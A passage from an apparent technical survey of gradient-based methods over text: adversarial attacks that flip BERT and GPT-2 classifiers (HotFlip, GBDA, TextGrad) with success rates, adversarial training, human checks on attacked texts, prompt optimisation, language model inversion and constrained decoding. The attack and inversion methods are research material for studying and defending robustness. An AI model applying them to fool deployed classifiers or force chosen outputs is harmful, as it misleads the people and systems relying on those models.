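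The method rarely worked on whole words. To preserve meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only between words of the same part of speech with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and did not replace common function words. On film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), they found only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. They attribute the difference between word-level and character-level attacks to how the models represent text. A word-level model looks up each word in a fixed embedding table, whereas a character-level model computes an embedding for any string, so a typo's embedding can be close to those of unrelated words. For example, the closest neighbours of "llps", a misspelling of "Alps", were "lips", "laps" and "legs".

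### The Gradient-based Distributional Attack

Guo and colleagues returned to optimising soft tokens, this time to attack transformers. Their Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA) searches for a probability distribution over altered texts. For a text of n tokens, it represents this distribution with an n × V matrix of logits, Θ.

GBDA's matrix of logits starts close to the original text. In each row, the original token's entry is 12 or 15 and all others are zero. With BERT's vocabulary, this gives the original token a probability of about 84% or 99%. Such peaked distributions have tiny logit gradients. The logits can still move, probably because GBDA uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each gradient by its recent size.

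Each iteration draws ten Gumbel-softmax samples from Θ, feeds the blended embeddings to the models and updates Θ to reduce

$$\mathcal L(\Theta)=\mathbb E\Big[\ell_{\text{attack}}+\lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\ell_{\text{fluency}}+\lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\big(1-R\big)\Big]$$

The attack loss compares the classifier's logit for the correct class, φ_y, with its highest logit for any other class:

$$\ell_{\text{attack}}=\max\Big(\varphi_y-\max_{k\neq y}\varphi_k+\kappa,\;0\Big)$$

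With κ = 5, a correct-class logit of 4 and a highest rival logit of 1, the loss is 8. It reaches zero only once the rival leads by 5, and from then on only the other two terms affect the optimisation. The margin also means the rival can lose some of its lead to the relaxation gap without the attack failing.

The fluency term is the negative log-probability of the soft text. R is BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. It takes the contextual vector of each original token, finds the best match among the vectors of the altered text and averages the matches, giving rare words more weight:

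$$R=\sum_{i} w_i \max_j\; v_i\cdot v'_j$$

Both penalties are soft, so a large enough gain in the attack loss can outweigh a change of meaning, and there is no hard limit on how many tokens change.

After 100 iterations, GBDA samples up to 100 discrete texts and stops at the first one that fools the classifier. The tokenizer may then split that text into different tokens from those sampled, for example turning "jui" and "cy" into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens, and Guo and colleagues report all accuracies after re-tokenizing.

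### What the distributional attack achieved

Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 test inputs per task. The table's similarity scores are cosine similarities between sentence embeddings of the original and altered texts. The embeddings come from an encoder that the attack did not optimise against.

| Dataset and task | GPT-2 accuracy before and after | Similarity | BERT accuracy before and after | Similarity |
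|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, article topics | 99.2% → 5.2% | 0.91 | 99.2% → 7.1% | 0.80 |
| AG News, news topics | 94.8% → 6.6% | 0.90 | 95.1% → 2.5% | 0.82 |
| Yelp, review sentiment | 97.8% → 2.9% | 0.94 | 97.3% → 4.7% | 0.92 |
| IMDB, film review sentiment | 93.8% → 7.6% | 0.98 | 93.0% → 3.0% | 0.92 |

On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 76–85% to 1.3–13.5%, depending on the model and set-up. Attacking each text took about 20 seconds.

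The attack also transferred well to other models, using only their predicted labels. Optimising Θ against GPT-2 and drawing up to 1,000 samples per text reduced BERT's accuracy to 8.8% on AG News, 2.6% on Yelp and 8.5% on IMDB. BERT-Attack, which proposes replacement words with a masked language model and needs the target's probabilities, reduced it to 10.6%, 5.1% and 11.4%, with two to six times as many queries. The transferred attack reduced RoBERTa's accuracy to 10.7% on AG News and 17.4% on IMDB. However, similarity to the original text on AG News was 0.69, compared with 0.82 for the direct attack on BERT, and a weaker similarity penalty made texts transfer better. Part of the attack's success on other models therefore seems to come from changing the text more.

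The published examples suggest that some edits change the text's meaning. In one, GPT-2 changes its answer from contradiction to entailment when "no assigned value" for pesticide concentration becomes "varying assigned value", an edit that removes the negation. In another, the predicted topic of a story changes from science to business when "personal computers" becomes "personal consumers". Guo and colleagues say their edits preserve most of the meaning, but a careful reader could agree with the classifier's new answer in both cases.

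### TextGrad: choosing where to edit as well as what to write

GBDA optimises n × V numbers, although most successful attacks change only a few tokens. *TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) separates the choice of position from the choice of word. For each position, a masked language model proposes a short list of candidates. A relaxed variable z_i gives the probability of editing position i, and a distribution u_i gives the probability of each candidate there. The z values must sum to at most k, which Hou and colleagues set at 25% of the number of words.

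At each step, TextGrad samples 20 discrete edits from z and u, runs the classifier on the resulting texts and averages the gradients. Like the straight-through estimator, it runs the classifier only on real texts, not on blends. TextGrad then takes a gradient step and moves z and u to the nearest values that satisfy the constraints, a procedure called projected gradient descent. In the earlier three-token example, a direct step on the probabilities produced the invalid result (−2/3, 1/3, 4/3). The nearest valid distribution is (0, 0, 1), which puts all the probability on *good*.

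TextGrad's objective combines an attack loss, which is zero once the classifier's prediction changes, with a penalty for making the text less probable under the masked language model. After 20 steps, TextGrad samples 20 texts and keeps the successful one with the lowest perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns the text a higher probability. If none succeeds, it starts again, up to ten times.

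On SST-2, the two-class version of the film review dataset, TextGrad changed BERT's prediction in 93.5% of attacks, compared with 85.7% for GBDA and 56.1% for HotFlip using TextGrad's candidate lists. It took 3.7 seconds per text, compared with 11.4 for GBDA, and its texts had lower perplexity. Removing the restarts reduced success to 90.3%, and removing the sampling step as well reduced it to 78.3%. The second drop shows how much the search gains from evaluating real tokens during optimisation. TextGrad's attacks transferred between models less well than GBDA's. When Hou and colleagues took texts found on one of three models and tested them on another, between 50% and 65% succeeded.

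GBDA's success rate differed greatly between the two papers. On AG News with BERT, Guo and colleagues' figures imply success on about 97% of correctly classified articles, while Hou and colleagues measured 70.3%. The most likely reason is the similarity penalty. Hou and colleagues found the altered texts very poor at low settings, so they raised its weight, λ_sim, to 200, the top of the range Guo and colleagues had searched. Finding a good setting also takes a lot of computation. *SPARTA* (2025), which adapted GBDA to a model that finds objects in images from written descriptions, reports a search of about 31 hours on 24 GPUs.

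### Training classifiers on the attacks

Adversarial training adds attacked texts, with their original labels, to the training data. HotFlip made this practical because it needs only one backward pass to find all the swaps for a text. Training on its examples reduced the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3% and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary articles. A method that uses less computation, adding worst-case noise to the embeddings without producing real text, reduced the success rate only to 87.4%.

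Hou and colleagues repeated the comparison on SST-2, using BERT and more attacks. The table shows accuracy on ordinary reviews and on reviews altered by each attack.

| Training | Ordinary reviews | TextGrad | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.1% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| Worst-case noise in embeddings | 92.3% | 10.2% | 23.7% | 12.5% | 15.5% |
| TextFooler examples | 88.2% | 16.0% | 49.7% | 20.8% | 19.8% |
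| TextGrad examples | 80.4% | 50.6% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 41.1% |

The last two columns are the fairest test, since neither BERT-Attack nor BAE supplied training examples. Training with TextGrad gives an average accuracy of 34% there, against 20% for training with TextFooler, an attack that swaps in words with similar embeddings. Noise in the embeddings hardly helped against any attack that used real words, which agrees with the HotFlip result. (Researchers have since tried related perturbations in the safety training of chat models.)

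The gain in robustness came with a 12.7-point drop in accuracy on ordinary reviews. Hou and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but the cause may be simpler. If an attack changes what a review means, the classifier learns the wrong label for it during adversarial training.

### Do human readers still give the original label?

Hou and colleagues' own check makes that explanation plausible. Four annotators labelled 200 successful attacks on SST-2, half from TextGrad and half from BAE. They gave the original label to 43.5% of TextGrad's texts and 39.75% of BAE's. Guessing between the two possible labels would produce 50%, so the annotators agreed with the fooled classifier more often than with the dataset. If the sample is typical, TextGrad's success rate of 93.5% means valid attacks on about 41% of reviews.

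The largest study of the question is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), in which 378 people judged film and service reviews altered by nine word-level attacks. These included BAE but not HotFlip, GBDA or TextGrad. Other researchers ran smaller checks on attacks that change characters. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) includes one such check. Its attack uses Gumbel-softmax to replace pieces of words with similar-looking pieces, as in "econ0my", and reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News to 3.2%.

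| Attack | What it changes | Correct human labels, original texts | Correct human labels, altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, AG News | Characters | 87.5% | 85.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, AG News | Characters | 90.3% | 80.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, Yelp | Characters | 91.2% | 82.2% |
| Nine attacks, reviews | Words | 88.8% | 71.9% |
| BAE alone, reviews | Words | 88.8% | 55.4% |
| TextFooler alone, reviews | Words | 88.8% | 85.9% |

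Misspellings mostly preserve the label but are easy to notice. Liu and colleagues' judges identified more than 90% of the altered words and could correct most of them, so a spelling checker might stop many of these attacks. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, altered words were less obvious, but participants still recognised 60.3% of the texts as computer-altered.

The difference between BAE and TextFooler probably comes from where they get their candidate words. BAE and TextGrad use a masked language model, which proposes words that fit the sentence, and *bad* fits "a ___ movie" as well as *good* does. TextGrad removes known antonyms with a dictionary, but a word can reverse a review's sentiment without being listed as an antonym.

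*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reported a more encouraging result, with human accuracy on 100 altered IMDB reviews only 2% lower than on the originals. However, IMDB reviews are long, so a few changed words leave plenty of other evidence of the writer's opinion. There is less in SST-2 reviews, which are often a single sentence.

### Classifiers and attacks in 2025 and 2026

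Recent work confirms that these attacks often change the meaning of the text. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to check film reviews altered by five word-level attacks on BERT, and between 61% and 66% passed its test for preserved meaning. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites TextGrad's human evaluation as a reason to change characters instead of tokens.

The vulnerability looks less universal than it did in 2022. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that classic attacks, including synonym substitution and search-based methods, barely affect Jev, a current model for making calibrated decisions, so success rates measured on BERT may not apply to newer systems. But the benchmark's attacks are black-box, so they don't show how Jev would fare against an attacker who can compute its gradients.

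Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give another reason to be cautious about failed attacks. They generated up to 40 paraphrases of each financial sentence, and for about 39% of sentences at least one paraphrase changed FinBERT's answer. The linear estimate predicted that 97% were vulnerable. The gap arose partly because the estimate tends to overpredict, but also because the paraphrases covered very little of the direction that affected the classifier's output. The success rate kept rising as they added paraphrases, from 11% with four to 31% with 25. The gradient was still useful for finding weak points. They computed a vulnerability score from it that, 91% of the time, ranked a sentence that a typical-sized paraphrase could flip above one that it could not.

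## Optimised prompts and the loss in turning them into words, 2020–2026

Prompt optimisation searches for something to add to an input text so that a frozen model, one whose weights stay fixed, does a useful task such as labelling film reviews. Unlike attacks on classifiers, it doesn't change the text itself. The addition can be a string of real tokens or a series of vectors that don't correspond to any tokens. Vectors usually work better, but people can't read them, and other models generally can't use them. Much of the research since 2020 has aimed to find prompts made of words that work as well as vectors.

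### AutoPrompt: gradient search over real tokens

BERT and similar models learn by filling in blanks, so one way to use them without further training is to turn the task into a blank to fill. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, follow each review with a few trigger tokens, the same for every review, and then a blank. If the words in a set W_y all stand for label y, the model's probability for that label is

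$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{w \in W_y} p(\text{blank}=w \mid \text{prompt})$$

The search changes one trigger token at a time to raise this probability for the correct labels. It shortlists the 10 or 100 replacements with the best HotFlip estimates, runs the model with each, and keeps the one that gives the highest probability.

With these prompts, RoBERTa labelled 91.4% of SST-2 reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with a handwritten prompt and 96.7% after fine-tuning, which trains all the model's weights on the task. For BERT the figures were 82.3%, 63.2% and 93.5%. The best trigger tokens for RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", so a search limited to real tokens can still produce an unreadable prompt.

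Shin and colleagues also had BERT complete facts, such as a person's birthplace. Its top answer was right 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompts, and they concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than researchers had estimated. Part of the gain may instead come from what the search learns from its training data, which includes up to 1,000 facts per relation. The answers in those facts could not serve as trigger tokens, but the prompts often just made the most common label more likely. Accuracy on musicians' genres rose from 0.75% with a handwritten prompt to 55.4%, which could reflect better wording, a bias towards common genres, or both.

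### Prefix tuning and prompt tuning: vectors that stay vectors

Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, avoided discrete search by giving up on words. They add extra positions in front of the input and learn what the transformer stores there, a key and a value in every layer. PPLM also alters stored keys and values, but it computes a new change for every token of every text, while prefix tuning learns one set for a whole task. With P for the learned vectors and the model's weights fixed, the objective is

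$$\max_P \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid P, x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Training P directly was unstable, so they generate it from a smaller matrix through an additional network, which they discard afterwards.

"Prefix-Tuning: Optimizing Continuous Prompts for Generation" (2021) tested a prefix of trained vectors on turning data tables into sentences with a 345-million-parameter GPT-2. The prefix had 0.1% as many parameters as the model and scored 69.7 BLEU on restaurant descriptions, against 68.2 for fine-tuning. On another dataset, it scored 45.6 BLEU on topics absent from the training data, against 27.7 for fine-tuning. It did slightly worse than fine-tuning at summarising news articles.

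Li and Liang also tried learning only the input embeddings, which are soft tokens in the ordinary sense. Ten of them reached 62.2 BLEU on the restaurant data. Li and Liang argue that no prompt made of words can do better than learned embeddings, because every such prompt is one particular setting of the embeddings. The argument applies to prompts of the same length and assumes that the optimiser finds the best vectors.

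Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, kept the same objective but trained only vectors at the input of T5, a family of text-to-text models. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, this prompt tuning did worse than fine-tuning in small models but matched it at 11 billion parameters. Even a single vector gave strong results at that size. A five-vector prompt requires storing 20,480 numbers, compared with 11 billion for a fine-tuned copy of the model.

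Neither method needs to turn its vectors into words, so the relaxation gap never arises. Lester and colleagues looked up the tokens nearest to their vectors and found clusters of related words, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". In one question-answering task, about a fifth of the questions concerned nature or science, and the prompts for that task often lay near "science" and "technology". However, the nearest words made little sense when read as a sequence.

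### The nearest words can describe a different task

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested whether such words say anything reliable about what a soft prompt does. They chose a text with no connection to the task, with tokens t₁ to t_L, and trained a prompt of the same length to minimise

$$\ell(P) + \frac{\gamma}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \lVert P_i - e_{t_i}\rVert^2$$

where ℓ is the usual loss on the task. The second term pulls each vector towards the embedding of the corresponding token in the chosen text. They used 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences, with GPT-2 Large and five classification datasets.

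One of the resulting prompts sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another graded film reviews, and its nearest words were a line of computer code. Averaged over the five datasets, the nearest words overlapped 94% with the chosen text, and accuracy fell by only about 1.4% relative to unrestricted prompts. Prompts whose chosen text correctly described the task did no better, with an average loss of 1.6%.

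This happens because every token has a region of vectors closer to it than to any other token. In the earlier example, with *bad*, *fine* and *good* at −1, 0 and 1, every embedding between −0.5 and 0.5 is nearest to *fine*. An embedding of 0.45 is read as *fine* but scores −0.0025, almost the maximum, while *fine* itself scores −0.25. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the layers above can respond very differently to vectors in the same region. The effect grew with model size, as the accuracy lost fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

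The nearest words are therefore not good evidence of what a soft prompt does. Khashabi and colleagues deliberately pulled their prompts towards misleading text, so the words near an ordinary soft prompt may still be informative, as the science words suggest, but a reader can't tell from the words alone whether they are. Soft tokens that an optimiser holds as distributions have the same problem. A mixture of 55% *fine* and 45% *good* also has the embedding 0.45, but its most probable token is *fine*.

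The result also shows how a search for readable prompts can fail. If an optimiser scores the vectors on the task but their nearest words only on fluency, it can reach a high total score with fluent words that have nothing to do with the task.

Replacing each vector in an ordinary soft prompt with its nearest token usually produces gibberish, and *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that using this text as a prompt loses all of the soft prompt's gain. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) instead trained a model to translate soft prompts into fluent descriptions. Used as prompts, these descriptions kept on average 32% of the original performance, which improves on nearest tokens but still loses most of what the vectors contributed.

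### PEZ: gradients from real tokens, updates to a soft copy

One way to avoid this loss is to test real tokens throughout the optimisation. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, do this with an algorithm called PEZ, which keeps a continuous prompt P and repeats two operations:

$$P' = \text{Proj}(P), \qquad P \leftarrow P - \eta\,\nabla_{P'}\mathcal L(P')$$

Proj replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding, and η is the step size. The method always computes the loss 𝓛 and its gradient on real tokens, then uses the gradient to update the continuous copy of the prompt, much as the straight-through estimator does. A final projection turns this copy into the finished prompt.

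Earlier methods projected the prompt itself after every step, which can leave it stuck. Suppose the embedding in the three-token example starts at *bad* (−1), where the slope of the score is 3, and the step size is 0.1. One step moves it to −0.7, which is still nearest to *bad*, so projection returns it to −1 and the next step does the same. PEZ leaves the copy at −0.7. A second step, again using the gradient at *bad*, moves the copy to −0.4, where the nearest token is *fine*, a better choice.

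### Words that beat vectors on images

Wen and colleagues first used PEZ to find a prompt that recreates a given picture. They used CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors, placing matching images and texts close together. The loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the prompt's vector and the picture's. They then gave the prompt to the image generator Stable Diffusion and used a larger CLIP model, which was not used in the optimisation, to measure how closely the new image resembled the original.

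| Method | Tokens | LAION (web images) | MS COCO (photographs) | Celeb-A (celebrity portraits) | Lexica.art (AI art) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| FluentPrompt, which projects after every step | 8 | 0.688 | 0.671 | 0.583 | 0.702 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator, shortened | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
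| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

CLIP Interrogator combines an image-captioning model with a bank of more than 100,000 artist names and phrases. PEZ came close to its performance with about a tenth of the tokens and without a captioning model or phrase bank. PEZ's prompts mix gibberish with relevant words, such as "milkyway" and "campfire" for a picture containing both. Its advantage over projecting after every step was small.

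The soft prompt reached a better optimisation score than PEZ, but its images scored far lower on all four datasets, even though Stable Diffusion uses the same text encoder as the CLIP model that guided the search. Unrestricted vectors can probably match CLIP's image vector in ways that don't help the image generator, and restricting the search to real tokens rules out many of these. Similarly, longer prompts kept lowering the CLIP loss, but 16 tokens gave the best images.

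### The price of words in text classification

Wen and colleagues optimised and tested their text classification prompts on the same model, GPT-2 Large, and vector prompts were much more accurate than prompts made of words. The figures are accuracies with ten-token prompts.

| Prompt | SST-2 (film reviews) | AG News (topics) | Amazon (product reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template only | 80.8% | 58.3% | – |
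| FluentPrompt | 88.3% | 74.6% | 87.4% |
| PEZ | 88.1% | 76.9% | 87.8% |
| Soft prompt | 93.4% | 92.8% | 94.7% |

PEZ achieved 58% of the soft prompt's gain over the template alone on SST-2 and 54% on AG News. The difference was smaller when training data was scarce. With two examples per topic and three-token prompts, PEZ reached 70.9% accuracy on AG News and the soft prompt 74.9%, perhaps because there were too few examples to make full use of the soft prompt's flexibility.

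Unlike vectors, prompts made of words can be used with another model. Prompts optimised on GPT-2 Large raised the SST-2 accuracy of OPT-6.7B, a model almost nine times as large, from 58.7% to 72.4%. Adding a small fluency term to the loss made little difference on GPT-2 Large, but tended to help prompts transfer. The prompts were still ungrammatical, and one for SST-2 included "negative vibeThis immatureollywood".

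### Finding a prompt for a given output

Language model inversion is the search for a prompt that makes a model produce a particular text. Denamganaï and Subr (2026), in *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation*, do this by gradient descent on a randomly initialised N × V matrix of logits that represents a prompt of N tokens.

Like GBDA, the attack by Guo and colleagues, this approach feeds the model Gumbel-softmax samples of the prompt. It also takes a Gumbel-softmax sample of each output token and feeds it back into the model as the next soft token, so the gradient can pass from the end of the output to the prompt. The main method, DLMI, adds teacher forcing, in which the model reads the target's earlier tokens instead of its own soft ones when predicting each output token. This keeps an early error from disturbing the rest of the output, and the search needs fewer steps.

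DLMI also learns a separate temperature for each prompt position i:

$$\tau_i = \epsilon + \tau_0\,(1+\tanh\phi_i)$$

ε is a small constant, and the optimiser adjusts φ_i along with the logits. With τ₀ = 100, the temperature can range from almost 0 to about 200. Denamganaï and Subr consider learning the temperature the most important part of their method. Their version of GBDA, with a fixed temperature and no teacher forcing, barely outperformed the score-function estimator, which performed very poorly.

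They tested 20-token targets at five levels of difficulty. At level k, the target consists of tokens at or near the k-th place in the model's ranking of likely next tokens, so higher levels give stranger text. They let the model continue the optimised prompt greedily and measured the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both the output and the target. The table averages their published examples for ten-token prompts after 2,048 steps, with five targets per level.

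| Difficulty k | SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 100% |
| 6 | 27% | 89% |
| 11 | 21% | 100% |
| 16 | 30% | 100% |
| 21 | 33% | 100% |

The larger model reproduced 24 of its 25 targets exactly. The smaller one reproduced only two, both at the lowest difficulty. Prompts of 80 tokens gave perfect or near-perfect results, depending on the model. Fewer than 20% of the prompts' tokens overlapped with the target, so the prompts did not succeed by quoting it.

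Short prompts are a handicap because greedy decoding gives each prompt exactly one output, and there are too few short prompts to cover the possible outputs. A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ prompts of ten tokens and about 10¹⁰² outputs of twenty, so the great majority of those outputs have no ten-token prompt that produces them. Prompts of 80 tokens remove this limit. Denamganaï and Subr did not vary the output length, so their results don't show how the method performs on a paragraph or a page.

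The prompts are extremely unnatural, with perplexities from about 148,000 to 31 million. A model that assigned equal probability to all 128,256 tokens at every position would give a perplexity of 128,256, so these prompts are less probable than they would be under such a model. Khashabi and colleagues predicted in 2021 that gradients could find an input that produces a chosen output, but that the input would probably be neither fluent nor meaningful.

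### Any prompt that works, or the original one

*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) addresses a harder problem, recovering the exact prompt that produced an output. Its method, SODA, also optimises logits. After every step, it runs the most probable tokens through the model and stops if they reproduce the known output, so a soft prompt counts as a success only if the corresponding real tokens work too.

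Given the complete logits for one output token, SODA recovered 79.5% of random prompts of one to ten tokens, while PEZ recovered 14.1%. Given 25 tokens of output text and no logits, SODA recovered 3.6%. Logits help because they almost always differ between prompts, even though many prompts lead to the same text. Skapars and colleagues found no false matches when they had the logits. Success also fell with prompt length, from 98.5% at five tokens to 13.6% at ten for a 33-million-parameter model. The search also requires either knowing the prompt's length in advance or trying several lengths.

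Denamganaï and Subr object that requiring an exact match counts a prompt as a failure even if it produces the target. When they compared outputs instead, DLMI did much better than SODA. However, they ran SODA for at most 2,048 steps, having seen no improvement after about 200, while Skapars and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 steps with repeated restarts.

The difference in goals may also explain why the two papers' findings on model size differ. Skapars and colleagues recovered five-token prompts 42.4% of the time from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 67.4% of the time from a 0.5-billion-parameter one. If larger models can be steered by a wider variety of inputs, as the results on prompt tuning and waywardness suggest, then increasing model size makes it easier to find some prompt that works without making it easier to find the original.

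### Readable prompts in 2026

Many researchers now avoid the loss in turning optimised prompts into words by searching for prompts in ordinary language. *Modular Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes a shift from continuous vectors to methods in which language models write candidate prompts and rank them. These prompts stay readable, and the search can run without access to the model's weights.

Gradients remain useful for choosing among real tokens. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) studies models whose developers have edited a stored fact, and looks for a prefix that brings back the original answer. It learns one prefix as vectors and another as text. The text search ranks token swaps by gradient and tests them exactly, as AutoPrompt does. It accepts only sequences that stay the same when decoded to text and tokenized again, which avoids the re-tokenizing errors that affected GBDA.

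Other work treats the search as sampling. *BayesPrompt* (2026) looks for readable prompts that lead to a given answer, starting from the guess of a reverse language model, which predicts a prompt from its answer. *BayesPO* (2026) uses gradients to propose changes to a prompt ρ made of real tokens, and gives each prompt the energy

$$U(\rho) = -\log P(\rho) - \sum_{k} \log P(y_k \mid \rho, x_k)$$

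The first term is low when the prompt is plausible text, and the second is low when the prompt produces the right answers y_k to the example inputs x_k. Both terms apply to the same real tokens, so a nearby vector's good performance does not lower the loss of a fluent but irrelevant prompt.

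## Language models combined with constraints, 2021–2022

BayesPO's energy combines a prompt's plausibility and usefulness. Earlier methods used energies of this kind to generate responses. MuCoCO (2021) optimises a single text, COLD (2022) samples soft tokens represented as logits, and MuCoLa (2022) samples embeddings. All three revise a whole text at once, as the translation method of Hoang and colleagues did. They also let users add requirements without retraining the language model.

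### An energy for text

Each requirement has a constraint function f, such as a classifier's negative log-probability that a sentence is formal. Lower values mean that the text meets the requirement better. The energy adds these functions to the language model's own term, and lower energy means higher probability:

$$E(y) = -\log \pi(y\mid x) + \sum_i \lambda_i f_i(y), \qquad p(y) = \frac{\exp(-E(y))}{Z}$$

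The weights λ_i are zero or positive. With a single constraint f = −log p(a | y) of weight 1, exp(−E) equals π(y | x) p(a | y), the product of text probability and attribute probability that PPLM started from. A text whose energy is lower by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable.

Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible text, but Z is the same for all texts, so it doesn't affect the gradient and an optimiser can use the energy alone.

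### Thresholds in place of weights

The weights in a weighted sum are hard to choose. A sentence's negative log-probability may be in the tens while a similarity score stays between 0 and 1, so the similarity score can have no influence. Tuning the weights does not always help.

| Candidate | Negative log-probability | Informality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3 |
| B | 28 | 1 |
| C | 30 | 0 |

B has a lower weighted sum than A only if the weight on informality is above 4, and a lower one than C only if that weight is below 2. So no weight gives B the lowest sum, although B is the most probable translation with an informality of 1 or less. Kumar and colleagues saw a similar problem when they combined a translation model with a measure of similarity to the source. With each fixed weighting they tried, only one of the two losses fell.

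MuCoCO therefore states each requirement as a threshold. It minimises −log π(y | x) subject to f_i(y) ≤ ε_i, and handles the thresholds with Lagrange multipliers, which are weights that change during the optimisation:

$$\mathcal L = -\log \pi(y\mid x) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(f_i(y)-\epsilon_i\big), \qquad \lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta_2\,(f_i(y)-\epsilon_i)\big)$$

MuCoCO updates the soft tokens by gradient descent on 𝓛 and the multipliers by gradient ascent. For formality, the threshold is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, so a sentence meets the constraint if the classifier gives it at least a 50% chance of being formal. If the classifier gives it only a 10% chance, f is 2.30 and, with MuCoCO's step size of 2, the multiplier rises by 3.2 per step. At 80%, f is 0.22 and the multiplier falls by 0.94 per step.

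A multiplier of 3.2 would thus take four steps to return to zero, and meanwhile it would keep pushing the text towards formality even though the text was already formal enough. This delay makes the losses oscillate. MuCoCO reduces the oscillation by adding the current violation, f − ε, to the multiplier when it weights the constraint, so the weight rises as soon as a sentence exceeds the threshold and falls as soon as it no longer does.

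MuCoCO updates its soft tokens by exponentiated gradient descent. It uses the straight-through estimator to score real tokens, because optimisation had converged slowly in early experiments that fed the models blended embeddings.

Scoring real tokens was not enough to keep the text fluent. In other early runs, the sentences quickly satisfied the constraints but read badly, which Kumar and colleagues compare to adversarial examples. They therefore start with loose thresholds and tighten them during the run. The formality threshold starts at 10, a probability of about 0.005%, and tightens to 0.69 between steps 40 and 80 of a 100-step run. This lets the language model shape the sentence before the classifier has any influence.

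### MuCoCO on formality

Kumar and colleagues tested MuCoCO on rewriting 1,312 informal sentences in a formal style. Every row of the table uses the same rewriting model. FUDGE generates text left to right, adjusting each next-token distribution with a classifier trained on unfinished sentences.

| Decoding | Constraints | Judged fluent | Judged formal | Similarity to the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
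| Greedy | None | 91% | 78% | 0.69 |
| FUDGE | Formality | 90% | 85% | 0.71 |
| MuCoCO | Formality | 89% | 93% | 0.67 |
| MuCoCO | Formality and two measures of meaning | 93% | 92% | 0.71 |

With formality as the only constraint, MuCoCO made the text more formal but lost some of its meaning. Adding more constraints recovered the meaning with almost no loss of formality. A separate classifier measured formality, but it was trained on the same data as the classifier used in the constraint, so the two may share some errors.

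The translation test, which was harder, used 1,360 lines of French subtitles that beam search had translated informally. With the formality constraint alone, only 30% of MuCoCO's translations counted as formal, compared with 6% for FUDGE, and BLEU fell from 42.1 to 37.5. Adding a constraint on similarity to the source lowered the formal share to 23% but raised BLEU to 39.8. Two annotators compared 100 of these translations with beam search's for faithfulness and formality. Where they agreed, they preferred MuCoCO's in 37% of cases and beam search's in 18%.

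Thresholds are easier to interpret than weights, but a user can still set them too strictly. In one example input, the writer says their ex looked like King Kong. At a formality threshold of 50%, MuCoCO changes this to "looks similar to King Kong". At 90% and with a stricter similarity limit, the output ends "my ex possesses similar King Kong resemblance". The second output is less natural, but both the classifier and the similarity model score it as better.

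MuCoCO took about 90 minutes to decode 1,200 sentences, compared with 20 minutes for FUDGE and 2 to 5 for beam search. It also has to fix the output length before decoding, so it tries eleven lengths around that of the greedy output and keeps the best result.

### From one answer to many: Langevin dynamics

Gradient descent gives one answer for each starting point. An energy defines a whole distribution over texts, and samples from it would offer variety and a choice of candidates. Langevin dynamics obtains samples by adding random noise to every gradient step:

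$$\tilde y \leftarrow \tilde y - \eta\,\nabla E(\tilde y) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;z$$

Each entry of z is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. The gradient moves the vector towards low energy, and the noise moves it in random directions. With small steps and a long run, the share of time the vector spends in each region is roughly proportional to the integral of exp(−E) over that region.

In the earlier three-token example, *bad*, *fine* and *good* are at −1, 0 and 1. If the energy is the negative of the score, E = (e − 0.5)², gradient descent always ends at 0.5. Langevin dynamics on a bare embedding produces samples centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.71. Replacing each sample with the nearest token gives *bad* 8% of the time, *fine* 42% and *good* 50%. Sampling the tokens themselves in proportion to exp(−E) would give 6%, 47% and 47%. The results are close here, but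 the Langevin sampler draws vectors rather than tokens, and researchers later proved that such samplers can miss their target distribution over text.

### COLD's energy

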